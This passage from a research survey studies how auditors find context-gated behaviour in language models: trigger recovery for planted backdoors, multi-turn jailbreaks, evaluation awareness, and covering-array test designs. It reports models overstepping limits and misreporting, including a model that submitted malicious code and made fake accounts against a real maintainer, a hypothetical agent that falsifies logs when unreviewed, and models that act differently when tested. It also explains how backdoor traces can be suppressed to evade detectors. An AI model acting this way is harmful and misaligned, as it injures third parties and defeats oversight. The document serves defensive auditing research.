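The BadMagic backdoor requires both the trigger word and a harmful request. With full fine-tuning, the first ten candidates included "magic", "phishing", "scam" and "fraud", so the list covered both conditions. But it also included "wok" and "how", and the ranking didn't mark "magic" and "phishing" as a pair.

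The control models make these results harder to interpret. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. For BadMagic, classical music and Elon Musk, the trigger ranked as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. The ranking shows what the model learned to detect during fine-tuning, so the investigator still has to test whether a candidate changes the model's behavior. For a strict AND, those tests would have to include combinations of candidates.

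The weight comparison for behaviors is also easy to evade. Reordering and rescaling the network's hidden units leaves its function unchanged, but it moved the highest-ranked whale word from 1st to 101st. Comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text still ranked a whale word first. But on the version trained to avoid hinting at whales, the output comparison ranked the best whale word 8,582nd, while the weight comparison still ranked one first.

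In all these models, triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares, and they warn that with smaller shares, ordinary training could dominate the strongest directions.

### One piece of a phrase from the weights

Khilar searched for trigger phrases without running the suspect at all. The method takes the change $\Delta W$ in each early-layer matrix that reads the residual stream, and measures how strongly the change acts on each of SmolLM2's 49,152 tokens:

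$$\sigma(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M}\big\|\Delta W^{M}x_k\big\|.$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is a group of matrices in one layer, and $x_k$ is the vector for token $k$ as it reaches that layer in the trusted base model.

These raw scores mostly reflect the base model, and the correlation between the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes was 0.78. Khilar therefore ranked tokens by how many standard deviations each token's score was above its usual score in a handful of clean fine-tunes. The method takes each token's best result across the early layers and returns the highest-ranked token that consists of at least three letters.

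That token was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger".

The decoys in the training data make these phrases conjunctions of a sort. "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with a user's wrong answer, but Khilar also included phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" with correct answers. Neither word alone was enough to predict the behavior, so the model had to learn something about the combination. In six earlier designs of the same kind, deleting the recovered token from triggered prompts reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% on average, so the token was necessary in most cases.

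But "ledger" was only one key, and it also appears in the decoys, so an investigator who added it to a prompt might see nothing unusual. Khilar expects that an auditor could try the obvious completions and confirm the backdoor within minutes, but the 14 successes count only the single token. "Quartz" is two tokens in this vocabulary, so finding it by trying every pair of tokens would be slow. Trying whole words would be much faster if the missing part is an ordinary word.

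Reading further down the ranking might reveal the rest of the trigger. In three early models with the trigger "Deployment mode:", the pieces "ployment" and "mode" were the top two every time. But those rankings used a twin of each model, trained from the same random seed to answer honestly, and a real investigator would not have this twin. The trigger was also the most common prefix in that training data.

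Khilar's results are more specific to the backdoor than the other study's control models might suggest. In one comparison with the base model, the trigger word "protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models, and 107th in an honest twin. But 107th out of 49,152 is still high, so merely seeing the phrase in training had affected the twin.

The trace also isn't what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. An attacker can therefore suppress the trace with little effect on the backdoor. Adding the detection score to the training objective as a penalty cut trigger recovery from both designs tested to neither, while the backdoor kept working on every triggered prompt. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of each penalized model, so reporting one candidate per layer might recover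 it, but could also raise more false alarms on clean models.

Khilar also tried to score pairs of tokens directly, using the change in the attention matrices that determine how strongly one token attends to another. The score subtracted each token's separate effect and kept only the interaction, so this kind of score could reveal two keys as a pair. It did not find the triggers, but Khilar later found a bug in how the code handled token positions, so the idea remains untested.

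## Behavior gated by context that nobody planted

Comparing a suspect model with its base model makes sense if someone added the hidden behavior during fine-tuning. But models also act differently in different contexts when nobody intended them to. In those cases, there is no poisoned example for the model to leak and no known trigger to check an answer against.

### Jailbreaks spread over several messages

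A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user approaches the request over several messages. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that each message may look harmless while the accumulated context steers the model toward an unsafe answer. The attack might require all the turns together (an AND), but each turn might also add a little to the effect, or the order might matter.

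Suppose a model complies with a final request after four earlier turns. The table shows what an investigator would see under five different rules.

| Rule for compliance | Remove one earlier turn | Swap in a similar turn | Reorder the turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs these four particular turns | stops | stops | no change |
| Each turn adds 25 points to the probability | falls by 25 points | no change | no change |
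| Needs any four suggestive turns | stops | no change | no change |
| Needs any three suggestive turns | no change | no change | no change |
| Needs these four turns in this order | stops | stops | stops |

Removing one turn at a time gives the same result in three of the five rows. The third row may be common in practice, because an attacker who stops at the first success produces a conversation that only just crosses the threshold, which makes every turn look necessary. If the conversation had run for one more suggestive turn, every turn would look irrelevant. Deleting a turn also shortens the conversation, so it is better to replace the turn with a neutral message of similar length.

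*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) masked one turn at a time and found that only a few turns drove success. Which turns mattered depended on the stage of the conversation and the target model. This is evidence that success did not require every turn, though some low-scoring turns may have been redundant rather than irrelevant.

Order matters too. *SoK* (2026), a systematic review of these attacks, compared conversations of equal length whose questions became steadily more malicious, stayed mild, or came in mixed order. The rising order worked best on every model tested. The mixed-order comparison is the better test of order, because the mild conversations also differed in content. A plain AND or sum would have given the same result in any order.

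Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied the internal activations of two versions of Llama-3-8B. One version had "circuit breakers", extra training that disrupts the model's internal state when it starts to produce harmful text. The researchers trained classifiers on the activations to tell harmful from harmless single-turn answers, with at least 99.7% accuracy. They then took the final answer from a successful multi-turn jailbreak and fed it back to the model with only the last turn, the last two turns, and so on up to the full conversation.

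The classifiers labeled fewer of the answer's tokens harmful as the history grew longer, even though the answer's text never changed. The largest drop usually came from adding the second-to-last turn to the last one. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model stays in a "benign" internal state because no single message is explicitly harmful. This would help explain why circuit breakers trained on single-turn examples work poorly against these attacks.

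Adding turns from the end backward follows only one of the many orders that a Shapley value averages over. The drop shows what the second-to-last turn does when the earlier ones are missing, but not whether it is necessary when they are present. If the last message refers back to earlier answers, cutting them also changes the request. The detailed analysis covers five conversations, and the classifiers may have picked up some other difference between single-turn and multi-turn text.

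Putting the whole history into a single user message gave nearly the same results, so the boundaries between turns mattered little. Preventing the model from attending to its own earlier answers changed little in some conversations, but in others it made the final answer look more harmful, so in those cases the model's own words were part of the context that mattered.

The distinction between a sum and a conjunction also affects detection. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) describes defenses that accumulate evidence of risk over a conversation and others that reason over the whole dialogue. A running total suits risk that adds up gradually, but it would miss a strict conjunction of turns that each score zero. A detector that reads the turns together could in principle catch it.

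### A conjunction in the context window

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurement of an unplanted conjunction in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which bad behavior on one narrow subject spreads to unrelated questions. It usually follows fine-tuning, but they left the model's weights unchanged. They put eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports into a Gemini model's prompt, then asked it about something else.

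They independently varied whether the advice was harmful or safe, with lengths matched, and whether the prompt asked the model to continue in the same style. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers to 35 unrelated questions.

| Advice in the prompt | Asked to continue? | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | no | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful | yes | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe | no | 0.0% | 0.0% |
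| Safe | yes | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The second difference is 54.3 points for finance and 52.9 for sports, so nearly the whole effect requires both conditions. Liu and colleagues call this a conjunction, but they acknowledge that ordinary instruction following could explain it, because a model that simply continues the advice it is given will produce harmful text only when that advice is harmful.

In another experiment, the harmful advice appeared either as the model's own earlier answers or as the output of a software tool. When the prompt included the request to continue, Gemini's misalignment rate rose by about 45 points in both cases. Grok 4.1's rate on finance reached 35.2% when the advice appeared as its own answers, but stayed below 2% when it came from a tool. For Grok, the source of the text seems to be a third condition, although this experiment didn't include safe advice.

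The misalignment also occurred only without a system message telling the model to treat the block as untrusted evidence. Adding that message reduced misalignment from between 40% and 56% to zero. The conjunction had no effect on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5.

### Conduct in testing and in deployment

The Sleeper Agents models imitated a system that behaves well only while someone is testing it. Ordinary models can also recognize tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. If their behavior depends on whether they recognize a test, a safety test may never create the conditions that trigger the behavior it is meant to detect.

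*HarvestBench* (2026) measured this in a game where AI agents can pay to avoid running over animals. The experimenters ran the game 30 times with each of two altered briefings. When the briefing mentioned an evaluation, Claude Sonnet's kill rate fell from 19% to 10%, while Claude Haiku's showed no significant change. When the briefing listed the treatment of animals as part of the score, both models' rates fell below 1%. The second briefing also changed the task itself, so its larger effect doesn't measure evaluation awareness. In a different setting, *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) also found that the effect of explicit evaluation cues varied by model, with no large shared response.

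Leaving out such a cue doesn't produce a neutral prompt. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models put the probability that they were being evaluated at 15% to 55% even when the system prompt described a real deployment. With no system prompt, the probability was about as high or higher. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) recommends a neutral control to tell whether a test suppresses a behavior or a deployment cue amplifies it. But the first paper's results suggest that a model may interpret even an apparently neutral prompt as a test.

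Benchmark questions are often multiple choice and real users' questions usually aren't, so a classifier trained to detect tests might only be detecting multiple choice. To separate format from purpose, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) pairs both evaluation and deployment contexts with both benchmark and casual formats. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) applied the same kind of design to more than 30 open models and found systematic sensitivity to surface form across them.

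*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports the largest experiment of this kind. The researchers varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces, such as whether the AI's goals conflicted with the humans' goals and whether humans would review its actions. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and recorded unsanctioned acts, such as suppressing a message. Instructions and goal conflicts had large effects, while the prospect of human review had a weaker and less consistent effect.

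Their analysis adds one term per feature on the log-odds scale, with no interaction terms, so it can't show whether two features work together. Still, in a scenario about buying computer chips, three Claude models almost never took the unsanctioned action without a goal conflict, which suggests a gate. With the conflict, they often asked the user for clarification instead of sending a requested email, which may have been reasonable.

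The transcripts are public, so another researcher could add interaction terms to the fitted model and look for pairs of feature values that interact. The 12 features have about 7.4 million combinations of values, far more than the number of samples. But because the experimenters drew each feature's value at random, any two values of different features still occur together often. Even for two features with eight possible values each, a particular pair of values should appear in roughly 9,800 samples.

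### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model acted against real people outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In its reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as a simulated character.

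If the attack depended on that mistaken belief, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in October by replaying the run in a simulation. They started from a summary of the model's work just before it submitted the code, and inserted from 0 to 16 clarifications, in steps of two, that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person or that the internet was real. They ran 25 samples at each of the nine levels.

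The attack rate did not fall. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued in every sample, counting both preparing an attack and carrying one out. But its answers to direct questions changed. After about four clarifications on average, it said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person.

Information can thus change a model's answers without changing its actions. An investigator would rate the clarifications as important when scoring their effect on the answers, but would give them zero when scoring their effect on the attack. The result also makes it less likely that the false belief caused the behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues instead suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whichever conclusion lets it continue with its task, though they note that their evidence for this is indirect.

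They then added a section to the summary that explicitly prohibited the attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, down from 25 of 25. But they tested the prohibition only together with all 16 clarifications, so the replay can't show whether the prohibition would have worked alone.

Suspecting a test can also make a model more or less likely to attack. Mythos 5 justified attacking on the grounds that its target was simulated. Suspecting an alignment test, which checks whether a model keeps to its limits, generally led other models not to attack. If a cue suggests both a simulated target and an alignment test, its two effects could cancel out, and an experiment that varied only that cue might find no effect.

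In 100 simulated scenarios based on the incident, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models considered this far more often. Their lower rates may reflect better alignment, or they may partly depend on noticing the test.

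### Changing one cue at a time

An invented example shows how an experiment can miss this kind of gate. Suppose an AI agent sometimes falsifies a log, and an investigator suspects three cues: the request is informally worded, the customer accounts look real, and nobody appears to be reviewing the work. The agent falsifies the log in 42% of runs when all three cues are present and in 2% otherwise.

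| Informal wording | Real-looking accounts | No reviewer | Rate | One cue at a time | Four-run pair test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 2% | tested | tested |
| yes | no | no | 2% | tested | |
| no | yes | no | 2% | tested | |
| no | no | yes | 2% | tested | |
| yes | yes | no | 2% | | tested |
| yes | no | yes | 2% | | tested |
| no | yes | yes | 2% | | tested |
| yes | yes | yes | 42% | | |

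An investigator who starts with no cues and adds one at a time finds falsified logs in 2% of runs in every setting. With 800 runs divided equally among those four settings, each would produce about four falsified logs, and none of the cues would appear to matter.

A full factorial design tests all eight settings. With the same 800 runs, each setting gets 100, and the setting with all three cues produces about 42 falsified logs. Each cue now has a visible average effect, since the falsification rate is 12% across the four settings with the cue and 2% across the four without it. To find the interaction, the investigator calculates the second difference for two of the cues. It is 40 points when the third cue is present and 0 when it is absent, so all three cues are needed.

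Removing one cue at a time from the last row would also have worked, but only for an investigator who already had that case. The same limitation applies to planted triggers.

### Covering pairs and triples with few runs

Full factorial designs quickly become too large. Ten yes-or-no cues already have 1,024 settings. Software testers face the same problem and often use covering arrays. A covering array of strength $t$ is a list of test settings in which every combination of values for any $t$ factors appears at least once. Strength 2 covers all pairs, and strength 3 covers all triples.

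Testing every pair of ten yes-or-no cues in all four on/off combinations takes only six runs. All ten cues are off in the first run. Each cue is on in a different set of three of the other five runs, and there are exactly ten such sets. Any two sets overlap, so every pair of cues is on together at least once. No two sets are the same, so each cue is also on at least once while the other is off. Covering every triple takes 12 runs.

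Factors can have more than two values. *A New Approach to Speed up Combinatorial Search Strategies* (2019) gives a nine-run array that covers all pairs of values for four factors with three values each, compared with 81 runs for the full design. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) explains that the approach works for software because interactions among only a few parameters cause most failures. Whether this also holds for language model behavior is an open question.

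The four-run pair test in the table is a covering array of strength 2, meaning it includes every combination of values for any two cues. It misses the gate because no run turns on all three cues. It would have found a gate that needed only two cues, and it takes no more runs than changing one cue at a time.

Using a covering array also means assuming that a fault appears whenever its conditions are met. A language model samples its responses, so a behavior with a 42% rate has a 58% chance of not appearing in a single run. Running each setting ten times reduces that chance to about 0.4%. A behavior that appears only 2% of the time when all its conditions are met would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

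When the behavior does appear, the array doesn't show which cues caused it, because a setting of ten cues contains 45 pairs. But the investigator now has an input that triggers the behavior, and can use leave-one-out, with enough repeats, to find which cues are necessary.

The guarantee also depends on how the investigator divides the situation into factors. *M³-Test* (2026), which applies covering arrays to models that answer questions about images, gives an example. If the factors are the altered image and the altered text, covering all pairs means testing every image with every text. If the investigator instead describes each alteration by its type and strength, there are four factors, and a smaller array can cover all pairs. But a failure that depends on one particular image and one particular text may then depend on a specific combination of all four factors, which a pairwise array can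 miss.

### Keys that nobody wrote down

With a planted trigger, the experimenter can list the keys and check whether a method has found them. When nobody planted the behavior, the keys may be concepts that the model infers. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that activations distinguish evaluation from deployment even though nobody had explicitly trained the models to do this. A model could infer that it is being tested from the format of a question, an unrealistic name or an overly convenient file. If any one of these cues is enough, they are redundant, and leave-one-out can miss them all.

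The model's inference can also be wrong. When AISI asked Mythos 5 whether the software maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence of a simulation in 90% of its answers, though many human developers keep such a file. An experimenter can control what the prompt contains but not what the model concludes from it, so two prompts with the same cue may not both meet the condition that triggers the behavior.

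Some accidental gates are closer to ordinary trigger words. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) studied a training method that uses a special token to keep unsafe behavior separate from a model's normal behavior. Prompts resembling those used in training brought the unsafe behavior back, often even when they negated the token. Here the model responded more to the token than to its meaning. But replacing the token with English synonyms also often worked, and all these effects varied widely in strength between training runs. So an investigator can't assume in advance that the trigger is a word or that it is a concept.

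Covering arrays can handle behavior that appears only when a cue is absent, because they test each cue both on and off. But the cue still has to be on the investigator's list. A system message like the one that stopped the misalignment in Gemini, for example, would have to be listed. Nobody knows how many cues a gate needs, either. If it needs an eleventh that the investigator didn't think of, all 1,024 settings of the other ten may lack it, and even a full factorial design will then miss the behavior.
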